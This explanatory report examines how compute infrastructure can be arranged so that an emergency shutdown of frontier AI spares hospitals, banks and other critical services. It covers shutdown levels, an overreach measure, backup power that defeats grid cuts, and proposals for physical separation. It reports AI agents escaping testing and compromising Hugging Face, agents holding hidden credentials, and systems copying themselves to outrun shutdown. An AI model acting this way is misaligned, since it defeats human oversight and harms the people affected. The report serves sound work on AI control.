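# Designing compute infrastructure so that emergency AI shutdown can be proportionate

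## Why stopping an AI system can stop other services

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is a quick stop to prevent serious harm, carried out by the company that runs the system or on the order of a public authority. The target in current debate is usually frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which companies train with very large amounts of computing. These systems run in data centers, as do critical services such as hospital records, emergency call systems and payments. A service is critical if losing it quickly endangers life, safety or the basic working of society. If stopping the AI also stops a hospital's records, the shutdown causes collateral harm, meaning harm to people and services that are not its target. The extent of this harm depends greatly on how engineers arranged the machines, power and software, often years before anyone considered a shutdown.

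Emergency AI shutdown became a practical issue in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped to the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Members of Congress then introduced several bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. That bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By then, a series of outages in email, air travel and banking had made people nervous about how fragile such services are, while fear of runaway agents had renewed calls for kill switches, as Giella reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch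 as Democrats take Congress* (2026). These two concerns conflict because a crude kill switch can itself cause an outage.

### What a data center contains, and who shares it

A data center houses computers, called servers, and the equipment that keeps them running. The servers sit in racks, which Citizen Digital's *Data centers* describes as metal closets lined up in rows, and a large site can hold tens of thousands of servers. Some servers use ordinary processors, while those for AI also have accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Storage systems hold the data, switches connect the machines to one another, and routers direct the traffic. Cooling equipment removes the heat. Electricity comes from the grid, with batteries and generators as backup. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use about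 60% of the electricity in a modern data center on average, and that cooling uses from 7% in an efficient, very large site to over 30% in a less efficient corporate one.

The effect of a shutdown on other services depends on how many customers share the equipment being shut off. A server may work for a single customer, but a cooling loop, generator or main router commonly serves a whole hall or building, so cutting power closer to the grid connection stops more unrelated work. Cutting the grid connection itself may also fail to stop anything, because batteries and generators are designed to take over when grid power fails. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they had lost the grid.

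Customers also share software. The programs they run are called workloads, and separate software called the control plane creates, schedules, authorizes and stops them. The control plane can stop one workload without stopping others on the same machine, which a power switch cannot do. But those other workloads usually depend on the same control plane, so a fault in it or a careless command through it can affect them all.

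Who shares a data center with an AI company depends on how the company gets its computing capacity. Three arrangements are common, and Food & Water Watch (2026) divides the industry the same way. A company can run its own data center, where it owns the machines, controls the power and may be the only occupant. It can use colocation, renting space, power and cooling in a shared building for its own machines. The landlord controls the electricity but normally cannot see or manage what the machines are doing. Or the company can rent capacity from a cloud provider, which owns the machines, runs the control plane and sells computing on demand over the internet. A tenant is a customer whose workloads run alongside those of others on a provider's machines or in a provider's building. The arrangements can also nest, since a cloud provider may rent halls in another company's colocation building.

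The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, would impose security duties on colocation sites, which multiple organizations share, above 1 megawatt of computing load. A site that one organization runs purely for itself would be covered only from 10 megawatts. The law firm Gowling WLG attributes the higher threshold to the lower chance that trouble at a smaller single-user site will affect services that large numbers of people and businesses rely on. The bill concerns cyberattacks and outages, but the same reasoning applies to a deliberate shutdown.

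### Training and inference

Training an AI model and running it place different demands on computing hardware. Training runs huge quantities of data through the model to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of accelerators working in step for weeks or months, so developers concentrate it in a few very large sites. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or, where the model works as an agent, to take actions such as writing and executing code. A single copy needs only a small fraction of the machines used to train it, and a developer serves the public by running many copies at once.

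Colgan and colleagues point out that an AI system can run at many sites too small to have trained it, and that these are harder to spot. Operators spread a system further by placing copies near users to shorten delays, and in several regions so that one failure does not take down the service. A developer may also license its weights to another firm. In a scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation building. The original developer has no operational control over the resulting agent or the hardware.

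Halting training will probably disrupt few other services, because very large training clusters tend to run little else. Halting inference without disrupting others is harder. A running model serves customers, and could break into networks if it goes wrong, and it is more likely to share a building with other organizations' computing.

Sources disagree about how far any of this can work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down AI systems "relatively technically straightforward" so long as they are confined to data centers, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* says nearly all current AI runs in data centers operated by third parties. But in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues that AI is already on phones, laptops and networks, and that someone would have to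 find all of it first. The disagreement is smaller for the frontier systems that the shutdown bills target, because the models that fit on a phone are not among them. A narrow shutdown still depends on the system staying on hardware that someone can find. A system that copies itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order would threaten the whole approach, and Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug would then be unlikely to work.

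### Two routes to collateral harm

Shutting down an AI system can disrupt a service that has never used the AI, because the two share infrastructure. A data center fire unrelated to dangerous AI shows how this can happen. On 1 March 2026, objects struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and started a fire. The fire department cut the power to the facility and its generators while it fought the fire, according to the company's statement in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Every tenant there lost electricity, regardless of what it was running.

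Fortune (2026) reported that Iranian drones or missiles had struck three AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain, and that there were outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down, although the bank did not directly link this to AWS (GDN Online, *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*). The strikes themselves did much of the damage, so the outages cannot all be attributed to the firefighters cutting the power. Still, the firefighters were in a similar position to an official facing a dangerous AI system. They had a good reason to cut the power, but doing so also shut off the generators and affected every tenant. AWS advised customers to move their operations to unaffected regions. Moving a service to other machines or to a substitute when its usual host stops is called failover,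 and it helps customers who have prepared for it.

Stopping an AI system can also disrupt services that depend on the AI itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company must disable both models for every customer. Perez explains that Anthropic had no means of sorting users by nationality. Full access returned only on 1 July. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so the shutdown was precise at the level of infrastructure, but it still affected everyone who used the two models, in Britain as much as in America.

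The harm from losing access to an AI model depends on what its users have built with it. Someone drafting emails can switch to another model the same evening. But a business that has built one model into its daily operations could have its workflows disrupted overnight, as Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warned in the ITPro article. Critical services are moving toward this kind of dependence. Anthropic, for example, has announced an alliance with the IT company DXC to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. If a hospital's records are stored in the same building as the AI its staff use to read them, shutting down the building could cut off access to both.

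### Necessity and proportionality

Many legal systems require emergency measures to be necessary and proportionate, and ordinary moral judgment requires much the same. Necessity means that the authority must use a less harmful measure if one would also remove the danger. Proportionality means that the harm the action does must not be excessive in relation to the danger it meets or the aim it serves. Lawyers often treat necessity as part of proportionality. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on possible legal rights for AI systems, does so when it requires "the least restrictive means adequate to the legitimate aim", and it concludes that a temporary suspension is easier to justify than deletion. A gentler measure that leaves the dangerous system running would not be adequate.

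Suppose a dangerous model runs in one hall of a ten-hall building, and the other nine halls hold, among other things, the records of several hospitals. If the operator can stop the model by cutting off its hall alone, the necessity test rules out cutting off the whole building. If the only switch is for the whole building, using it passes the necessity test because nothing milder would work, and the authority must then decide whether the shutdown is proportionate. It probably is if the model is about to cause mass deaths. If the model is breaking into company networks, the shutdown may well be disproportionate, and the authority must then leave the model running or do more harm than the danger warrants. The same law applies in both cases, but the authority's options depend on whether the building was designed with the circuits, cabling and software to cut off a single hall, because nobody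 can add them during an emergency.

Officials will also be unsure how serious the danger is. Anthropic disputed the evidence behind the June order, saying that the weakness in its safeguards was narrow and that the same capability was widely available elsewhere. Perez uses the stop button on an escalator to show that failing to stop a system and stopping it needlessly can both cause harm. At a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes and none of them pressed the button, but pressing it needlessly can injure people standing on the steps. Officials need less certainty to order a stop that does less harm to bystanders, so a narrow switch may be used sooner as well as do less damage.

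### Separation and finer shutdown

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with an AI treaty, briefly mentions both of the main remedies. Unplugging an entire data center would harm outsiders if it also held important non-AI computing, so the study advises against housing AI systems alongside such computing. (It calls this "co-location," which here does not mean renting space in a colocation building.) It also considers unplugging particular chips or servers and leaving the rest of the data center powered.

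One remedy is separation, which means keeping frontier AI apart from critical services. Physical separation puts them on different machines in different halls, buildings or sites, with separate power and network feeds. Logical separation keeps them apart with software, identity systems and network rules, though they may share a site or even machines. The other remedy is granularity, which describes how small the available shutdown units are and how closely they match what has to be stopped. A shutdown unit is the smallest set of things that a given switch or order stops together, such as one customer's account, a cluster of machines, a building or a whole campus. In June the smallest unit Anthropic had for the purpose was a model and all its users. It could have had a smaller one if it had divided its users among serving pools. A serving pool is a group of machines that runs one model for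 a defined set of users and that an operator can stop without stopping the other pools.

Physically separating the AI from other services protects a hospital whose records would otherwise share a building with it, but doesn't help a hospital that uses the AI. Finer shutdown, which stops only some units, can help both hospitals if the danger is in those units and not in the model itself. If every copy of the model is dangerous, every pool has to stop, and failover to something else is the only remedy left for the hospital that uses the AI.

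It is doubtful that anyone would pay to separate AI systems from other services and to install switches that can shut down smaller parts of the infrastructure. Cloud providers make money by running many customers' work in the same buildings and on the same machines. Separation would reduce that sharing, and the switches would cost money now to prepare for an emergency that may never come.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could today cut an escaped system's power both quickly and lawfully. A switch that shut down fewer services would weaken the objection that a shutdown does too much harm, but it would not give anyone the authority to use it. It could even add to distrust between countries. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the June order would have cut off only foreigners. By July, Washington's restrictions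 on new models had already set off so much foreign talk of an American "kill switch" that the Secretary of State asked US diplomats to push back against it, according to a Reuters report that Politico cited in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

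## The levels at which AI computing can be stopped

Operators can stop an AI system at several levels, from revoking one customer's access to cutting the electricity to a whole campus. In their white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to an out-of-control system: (1) detection and monitoring, (2) voluntary disconnection from the network and revocation of credentials, (3) shutdown of the model, (4) shutdown of the facility, (5) compelled disconnection from the network, and (6) disconnection from the electricity grid. Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response.

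The ladder has no step between revoking credentials and shutting down the model for everyone, but operators can often shut down a single running copy of the model or a single serving pool. Adding these two steps, and leaving out monitoring because it stops nothing by itself, gives seven levels: account, running copy, serving pool, whole model, building, network connection and grid supply.

### Accounts, running copies and whole models

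The four smallest levels work through software. One is revoking a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that lets a person or program use a system. The developer or cloud provider that issued it can usually revoke it within minutes, though work already under way may continue until the software next checks the credential. This is usually the narrowest level because it stops only the work that relies on that account. It can still stop too much, for example if a hospital runs its patient records and a misbehaving AI agent under one cloud account. It can also stop too little, because an agent may hold credentials or accounts that no human knows about, as Colgan and colleagues warn.

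A running instance is one copy of the model, or one agent at work. The operator stops it through the control plane within minutes. A copy of a popular model typically answers many users at once, so stopping it makes all their requests fail, although most users can try again and reach another copy. Stopping an instance often fails because cloud software commonly treats a stopped copy as a fault and starts a replacement, which the operator also has to cancel. Large systems are harder to stop this way. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies could turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers and have no single off switch.

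Small stops are the easiest to automate. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system, in which one AI system monitors others. Axios reports that the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A false alarm that stops one agent may delay its user by a few minutes, so software can reasonably act without waiting for a person. But few hospitals would let software cut power to the building that holds their records without a person's approval.

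Stopping a serving pool takes every user in that pool offline. The developer can do it on its own machines, and a cloud provider can do it on machines it rents out. It takes minutes if the operator lets current requests finish, and less if it does not. The stop fails if the load balancer sends the target's requests to another pool, so the operator must also refuse them where they enter the service. In training, the corresponding unit is the cluster. A large cluster usually works on a single training run, and developers save its progress at intervals, so the developer mainly loses some computing time if the stop was a mistake.

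Only the developer can withdraw a whole model, and it can do so quickly wherever it controls the machines. All users lose the model at once, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and so do any critical services that depend on it. Colgan and colleagues expect withdrawal to fail when copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control, such as the machines of a firm that has licensed the weights. Stopping those copies requires help from the people who run the machines, the building or the network.

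### Buildings and network connections

Switching off the right building requires knowing where the AI system is running, whereas an operator can revoke an account without knowing which machines it uses. The appendix on emergency shutdown in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore begins with finding the hardware, for example by tracing the system's IP address. In the optimistic case, the system is running in a few data centers that are easy to locate. In the pessimistic case, finding every copy could be effectively impossible.

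Once the authorities know which building is involved, its operator, who in a colocation building is the landlord, can switch it off. An emergency power switch works almost immediately, while an orderly shutdown takes longer but gives servers time to save their data. Both methods stop every tenant's servers. The main obstacles involve the operator, who may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, according to Colgan and colleagues. They write that a court order could overcome a refusal but would take time.

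The most precise levels, such as stopping a single account or workload, depend most on the operator's cooperation. Operators stop accounts and workloads through software every day, but a government trying to control an operator that resists cannot count on that cooperation. Barnett and colleagues rate how ready various controls are for governments that want to enforce a halt. They see no technological hurdles to controls installed in the data center itself, such as kill switches for chips or limits on the connections between them. They give controls that rely on software their lowest rating, which is reserved for technology without even a working prototype, and note that these controls may be easier to subvert. An authority facing an unwilling operator would therefore do better with switches on the equipment, although these stop all the work on a chip, whoever it belongs to.

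Disconnecting a building from the network leaves its machines running but prevents them from acting on anything outside. A developer or cloud provider can do this voluntarily by changing a few settings. Compelling a disconnection is much slower, because an authority must reach the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the colocation operator. Colgan and colleagues point out that missing a single path would leave the building connected, and that the legal powers for such an order are ill-suited, untested or both.

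For the other tenants, losing the network can be almost as bad as losing power, since a hospital cannot use records it cannot reach. Disconnection is easier to reverse, though, because the servers do not have to restart. Vermeer, writing about how to counter a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, concludes that cutting off whole regions of the internet would severely disrupt essential functions. He also doubts that it would fully work, because the internet has many alternative routes and extends across many countries.

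### Measuring how much else stops

Comparing these levels requires some measure of how much each of them stops besides the target. Overreach is the share of a shutdown unit that is not the target:

overreach = 1 − (target's share of the unit)

The share can be measured in users, machines or electricity. Electricity is convenient because operators meter it. An overreach of 0% means that the stop affects only the target, and one close to 100% means that nearly everything it stops is outside the target.

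Suppose a campus uses 200 megawatts (MW) of power. Building A uses 100 MW for training and 50 MW for inference, and the inference machines form one serving pool. Building B uses 50 MW for general cloud computing, including hosting the records of a hospital that has no failover. The shutdown target is a customer whose agents use 5 MW of the inference power. No critical service depends on the AI in building A.

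| Shutdown unit | Power use stopped | Target's share | Overreach | Critical services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's account | 5 MW | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Serving pool | 50 MW | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Building A | 150 MW | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0 |
| Whole campus | 200 MW | 2.5% | 97.5% | 1 |

Most of the increase in overreach comes from stopping the pool instead of the account. Going from building A to the whole campus adds less than one percentage point, but it is the first step that cuts off the hospital's records. An official who looked only at overreach would see little reason to prefer building A to the campus, because the measure gives a megawatt of training the same weight as a megawatt of hospital records. The overreach figure must therefore be accompanied by a count of the critical services that would stop without failover.

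The two figures can rank the same measures in opposite orders. Suppose the same model runs on ten campuses like this one, using 50 MW on each. Withdrawing the model everywhere would stop 500 MW to reach a target of 5 MW, an overreach of 99%. This is higher than the overreach from cutting power to the whole campus, but the hospital's records would stay online. In this example, withdrawing the model is still the better choice if it is the narrowest measure that works.

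Overreach also depends on what the danger is. If the model itself is dangerous, and not just one customer's use of it, the target on this campus is all 50 MW of inference. The overreach of stopping the pool then falls from 90% to zero, while that of stopping building A falls to 66.7% and that of stopping the whole campus falls to 75%. Officials may not know at first which case they face, so they may have to estimate overreach for both.

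A stop with low overreach can still fail. Closing a customer's account, for example, has an overreach of 0% even if the customer's agents keep running on a second account that nobody has found. The necessity test therefore compares only units whose shutdown would remove the danger. Among these, the authority can choose the one that cuts off the fewest critical services and use overreach to decide between units that are otherwise equal.

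### Why cutting grid power may not stop the AI

The campus figure in the table assumes that every machine loses power. Disconnecting the campus from the grid would not achieve that. A utility can open the switches on a line quickly, but a data center can change to backup power even faster, so its computers keep working. In Roberts's *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (2026), Colin McCormick of Carbon Direct, a firm that advises utilities and technology companies, says the change takes around 20 milliseconds.

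The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, describes data centers' backup power equipment in its *Incident Review* of a 2024 grid disturbance. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the computers and switches them to batteries at once when the grid voltage drops. The batteries last only long enough to cover a brief disturbance or start a generator. Some data centers use UPS units of about 2 to 5 MW each, while others put much smaller units of 3 to 4 kW in the racks. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps the power flowing while a diesel engine starts.

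To cut power to the computers, someone has to open a switch between them and the batteries, or turn off the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. The firefighters in the UAE had the generators turned off along with the mains. An authority could order a grid cut without the operator's cooperation, but backup power largely removes that advantage, because this equipment is inside the site and belongs to its operator or landlord. The generators will eventually run out of fuel, but a dangerous agent could do a great deal of harm before then, and the operator may be able to get more fuel delivered.

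A grid cut could also black out homes and clinics that may share a power line or substation with the data center. Many of them have no generator, so in the worst case they would lose power while the AI kept running. Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". They see a role for it only after shutdown at the other levels has failed because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, its controls are compromised, or nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the grid only as a subject for research, for a system that has spread widely beyond data centers.

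Grid operators have procedures for reducing large customers' electricity use, but they designed these for other purposes. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, has proposed one for shortages. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM would notify utilities to reduce or transfer the demand of certain new large customers before households were cut off. Transferring demand presumably means moving it to the customers' own generators. That would relieve the grid as much as switching off the computers, but a dangerous AI system could keep running.

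### Data centers that left the grid in Virginia

Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and power line faults have tested their backup systems several times. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, causing another short circuit each time. NERC found that the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time. About 1,500 MW of data center demand disappeared from the grid. The data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them.

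Most of the lasting loss came with the third dip. Many data centers were set to switch to backup power, typically after three disturbances within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. As a result, about 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

The number of data centers involved is less certain than the megawatts. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, Wall Street Journal, 2026) puts it at about 70, while *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2025) gives 60. NERC's review gives no count. Blunt and Hiller also revealed a second event, in February 2025, when roughly 40 data centers switched to backup power after another high-voltage line malfunctioned. PJM dates it to 17 February and puts the lost demand at about 1,500 MW in each event.

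The third and largest event came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled loose, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a connection overheat. Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), which presents joint preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy, puts the first loss at 2,970 MW. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which triggered the transfer of another 1,099 MW about a minute later. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, more than a fifth of the electricity Dominion's area was using. The customers moved back to the grid within 30 minutes.

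These events show that dozens of data centers can leave the grid at once and keep running, for hours if necessary, and an official who ordered a grid cut should expect the same. They do not show how long a data center could keep running if an authority were determined to stop it. None of the events was an attempt to shut anything down, and in each case the grid supply was available again almost immediately, so the operators could have gone back to it when they chose.

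### What a sudden loss of demand does to the grid

The Virginia events also show that a shutdown can affect people with no connection to the data center. Power plants must always produce as much electricity as customers use. When demand suddenly drops, the generators speed up and the frequency of the supply rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Both changes can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. Operators respond by lowering the output of power plants and switching off capacitors, devices that raise the voltage. But according to POWER Magazine, a plant already at its minimum output cannot go lower. The magazine adds that none of this appears as a problem in a data center's own records, which helps explain why the industry was slow to take it seriously.

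So far, the grid has coped. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and the voltage at 7% above normal, and NERC concluded that neither posed a risk to reliability. After that event and the next, PJM's senior vice president of operations, Mike Bryson, told Blunt and Hiller that he worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 MW. Less than five months after they published his remarks, PJM lost about 3,800 MW. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and surplus power flowed into neighboring grids. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the voltage disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. PJM brought supply and demand back into balance, within its limits, in nine minutes (the rules allow 30) and reported no significant effect on reliability.

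A smaller grid might not cope as well. The Texas grid operator has estimated that losing more than about 2,600 MW at once would put its system at risk of failure, according to Blunt and Hiller. The loss in Virginia in July 2026 was nearly 50% larger than that.

Losing one 200 MW campus like the one in the example would be unlikely to cause trouble. McCormick says that many grids can handle the loss of 100 MW, and that the concern is several large sites dropping out together. An order to stop one company's models at every site could cause this. Individual sites are also growing. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* describes a newly approved campus in Utah that would need 9,000 MW. If it drew all of that from the grid, losing it would be a shock more than twice as large as the one in July 2026.

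Halting a very large training run through software strains the grid as much as cutting the power line, because the machines' electricity use falls within moments and leaves power plants with the same surplus. But a software stop does halt the AI, whereas a grid cut can cause the same strain while the AI keeps running on the data center's generators. With a software stop, the developer could also warn the grid operator and shut down one cluster after another over about ten minutes. For a load of several thousand megawatts, this would probably avoid most of the strain, if the danger allowed a ten-minute delay. Restarting needs similar care, since NERC warns that large loads returning all at once can also upset the balance between supply and demand.

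Officials planning such a shutdown would have little information about its effects. SAN reports that NERC evaluated about 33,000 MW of operating data center load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance. Because of that finding, NERC issued its highest-level alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), on 4 May to make utilities and grid operators address the risks. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for large computing loads by the end of 2026. NERC and PJM both sent the commission proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

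Part of this work concerns keeping data centers connected through brief faults. PJM (2026) has proposed rules for how large a change in voltage or frequency they must tolerate and how they must return to normal consumption afterward. NERC expects to have its own standards in 2027. Such rules should make accidental events like those in Virginia rarer, but they would not make a deliberate grid cut more effective, because a data center that stays connected through a dip of a few milliseconds will still start its generators when the supply does not come back.

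Draft rules on registration with NERC could be of more use in an emergency. Data centers do not currently have to register, but under the draft rules, which Wharton summarizes, the owners and operators of sites of 50 MW or more would have to if they connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or above. The authorities would then know whom to call at the largest sites. The register would not cover smaller sites, though, and the target in the campus example needs only 5 MW, a tenth of the threshold.

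## Physical separation of frontier AI from critical hosting

If frontier AI runs at a site where no hospital, bank or emergency service keeps its machines, an authority can use even a crude off switch there without cutting off those services. This matters most when the AI's operator is unwilling or unable to help, because the authority then has to act on buildings, cables and power lines.

### Degrees of separation

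An AI company can have its own racks in a shared hall, its own hall in a shared building, its own building on a shared campus, a building with its own power feed (a separate line and transformer, with separate batteries and generators), or a whole campus. Each successive degree of separation protects critical services from one more kind of shutdown.

| What the AI has to itself | Shutdowns that spare critical services | Shutdowns that still reach them |
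|---|---|---|
| Racks | Switching off or unplugging those racks | Cutting power to the hall |
| Hall | Cutting the hall's circuits | Using the building's emergency power switch |
| Building | Using the building's emergency power switch | Cutting a power line that the whole campus shares |
| Building and power feed | Cutting grid power and generators to that building | Cutting shared network cables, or evacuating the campus |
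| Campus | Cutting all power and network connections, or closing the site | Only those that disturb the wider grid |

The 200 MW campus in the earlier example is at the third of these degrees. Building A hosts only AI and building B holds the hospital's records, but both depend on one grid supply. If each building had its own feed, an authority could cut off 150 MW instead of 200 MW. Overreach would fall only from 97.5% to 96.7%, because all the other AI work in building A would still stop, but the number of critical services lost would fall from one to zero.

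### What else has to be separate

A separate building gives little protection if it relies on equipment in the building next door. Two buildings can have separate meters and still share a transformer, so opening one switch cuts power to both. Sharing backup equipment is worse, because turning off the AI's generators would also leave the hospital's machines without protection against a power cut.

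Cooling is easier to overlook. One plant often pumps chilled water to several halls. If its pumps draw their power from the AI building, cutting that building's power leaves the hospital's servers running without cooling, and the operator must soon shut them down or let them overheat. Network cables can cause similar trouble, because telecom companies often bring them into a campus through the same duct and connect them in the same room. An official disconnecting the AI there in a hurry may well disconnect everyone for fear of missing a cable.

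Staff also need to reach the critical machines while the AI site is closed. After the fire in the United Arab Emirates, AWS had to wait for official permission to restore power, according to IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), which reproduces the company's notices. If an AI building shares a gate or control room with the building that houses a hospital's servers, police who seal off the AI building to preserve evidence could keep out the technicians who maintain those servers. An operator can find many of these hidden connections by switching off the AI side during planned maintenance and checking what else fails.

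### Treaties that gather AI chips in declared facilities

Several proposals would move AI away from other computing, though for purposes other than making emergency shutdown proportionate. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require countries to put every large cluster of AI chips in a facility that they declare to an international body and open to inspectors. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find, list and gather these clusters.

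One clause commits countries to "avoid co-locating" AI chips with other computer hardware in the declared facilities, except hardware that supports the chips. This is meant to help verification, because inspectors can more easily check what the chips are doing in a building that contains little else. The draft cites the 1991 nuclear arms treaty START I, which banned intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier.

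The commitment is weak, since Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that separation is not strictly necessary. AI chips often share buildings with other hardware today, and moving them might be more inconvenient than monitoring mixed sites. They are also not much concerned about collateral harm, and decline to recommend that AI clusters be far from cities partly because they think authorities could probably shut data centers down without causing much harm of this kind. This is plausible for a building that holds only AI chips, but much less so for the mixed sites they would tolerate.

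The draft also separates computing by chip type, regardless of how dangerous the computing is. Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would count as a large cluster. A hospital group that ran a diagnostic model on three such servers would have to declare the site or move the chips to a larger data center and use them remotely. If it moved them, its patient records would be further from frontier AI, but its diagnostic model could end up in the same building as frontier AI and go offline whenever that building was shut down.

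Separation might not last under such a treaty either. Scher and colleagues expect that, after perhaps two to five years of development, chips with built-in monitoring could make it unnecessary to gather chips in declared facilities. Inspectors would then have less reason to object to mixed sites, but shutting one down would do as much harm as before.

Barnett and colleagues also list centralizing AI computing in a small number of registered data centers among the measures that could support a halt. The stated purpose is to simplify tracking and control, and they expect implementation to take significant effort.

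### Special compute zones

The think tank IFP has proposed that the US government create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, companies would commit to protecting their models from theft by foreign states. Suitable places include federal land, sites with nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, and areas with good prospects for geothermal power.

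The zones are meant to speed up construction and improve security, but they would also put a great deal of training far from the servers that hospitals and banks rely on. Training clusters can be built wherever there is power, but IFP expects data centers that serve models to users to be closer to customers, so the zones would do least to separate inference from those servers.

A zone with its own power plants would give the AI a completely separate feed, but cutting grid power would not stop the AI, because the plants could keep it running. If a 5 GW cluster took all its power from the grid instead, stopping it suddenly would remove about a third more demand than the grid lost in Virginia in July 2026.

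### Disclosure at grid connection

Governments could also require a large data center applying for a grid connection to disclose whether it will run frontier training, frontier inference or ordinary cloud computing, who its main customers are, and which critical services would stop if it lost power. Utilities already ask some customers about their computing. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate category for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more. It can make these customers cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

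Such disclosure is meant to tell authorities what is running where before an emergency. It would not by itself separate AI from critical services, but it could give companies a reason to separate them if sites without critical services got their connections sooner or paid less. However, grid operators try to spare hospitals and emergency services when power is short, so a company might choose to host a hospital's records in its AI building to protect the whole building from being cut off. To prevent this, the protection would have to apply only to the part of the site that serves the hospital, and that part would need its own power feed.

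Disclosures also go out of date, so an official who relied on the original form could shut down the wrong building. A hall that held ordinary servers when it was connected may hold accelerators two years later, and a cloud customer may resell capacity to someone the landlord has never heard of.

No one appears to have fully proposed how to separate frontier AI from critical services so that an emergency shutdown can be proportionate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closest, but contains only brief advice against housing AI alongside important non-AI computing. A rule designed for this purpose would probably list the critical services and forbid them to share a power feed, cooling plant or network entry with a large AI site, whether that site did training or inference.

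### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The Iranian strikes of March 2026 disabled some of AWS's buildings and left others running. AWS's notices put the first strike on 1 March, and Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported by 3 March that the company had confirmed drone damage. The date of 7 March given in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) must therefore be wrong.

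AWS divides its UAE region into three availability zones, each a group of one or more data centers. One zone lost power on the afternoon of 1 March, local time, when firefighters shut off the supply and the generators. A second had problems about 17 hours later. AWS then said that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that a nearby strike had damaged a facility in Bahrain.

The 17 hours between the two failures are the closest thing to a test of how well separate buildings contain a power cut. The company's main storage service, designed to survive the loss of one zone, kept working normally. AWS said that customers running applications in more than one zone were unaffected. But the separation was incomplete. Some network management requests failed across the region unless customers specified which zone or machine they meant, and heavy demand in the two healthy zones made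 it slower to start new machines there.

When the second zone failed, the storage service also began to fail, and customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region. The third zone's existing machines kept running because it had separate power, but some services there had problems because they depended on the other two zones.

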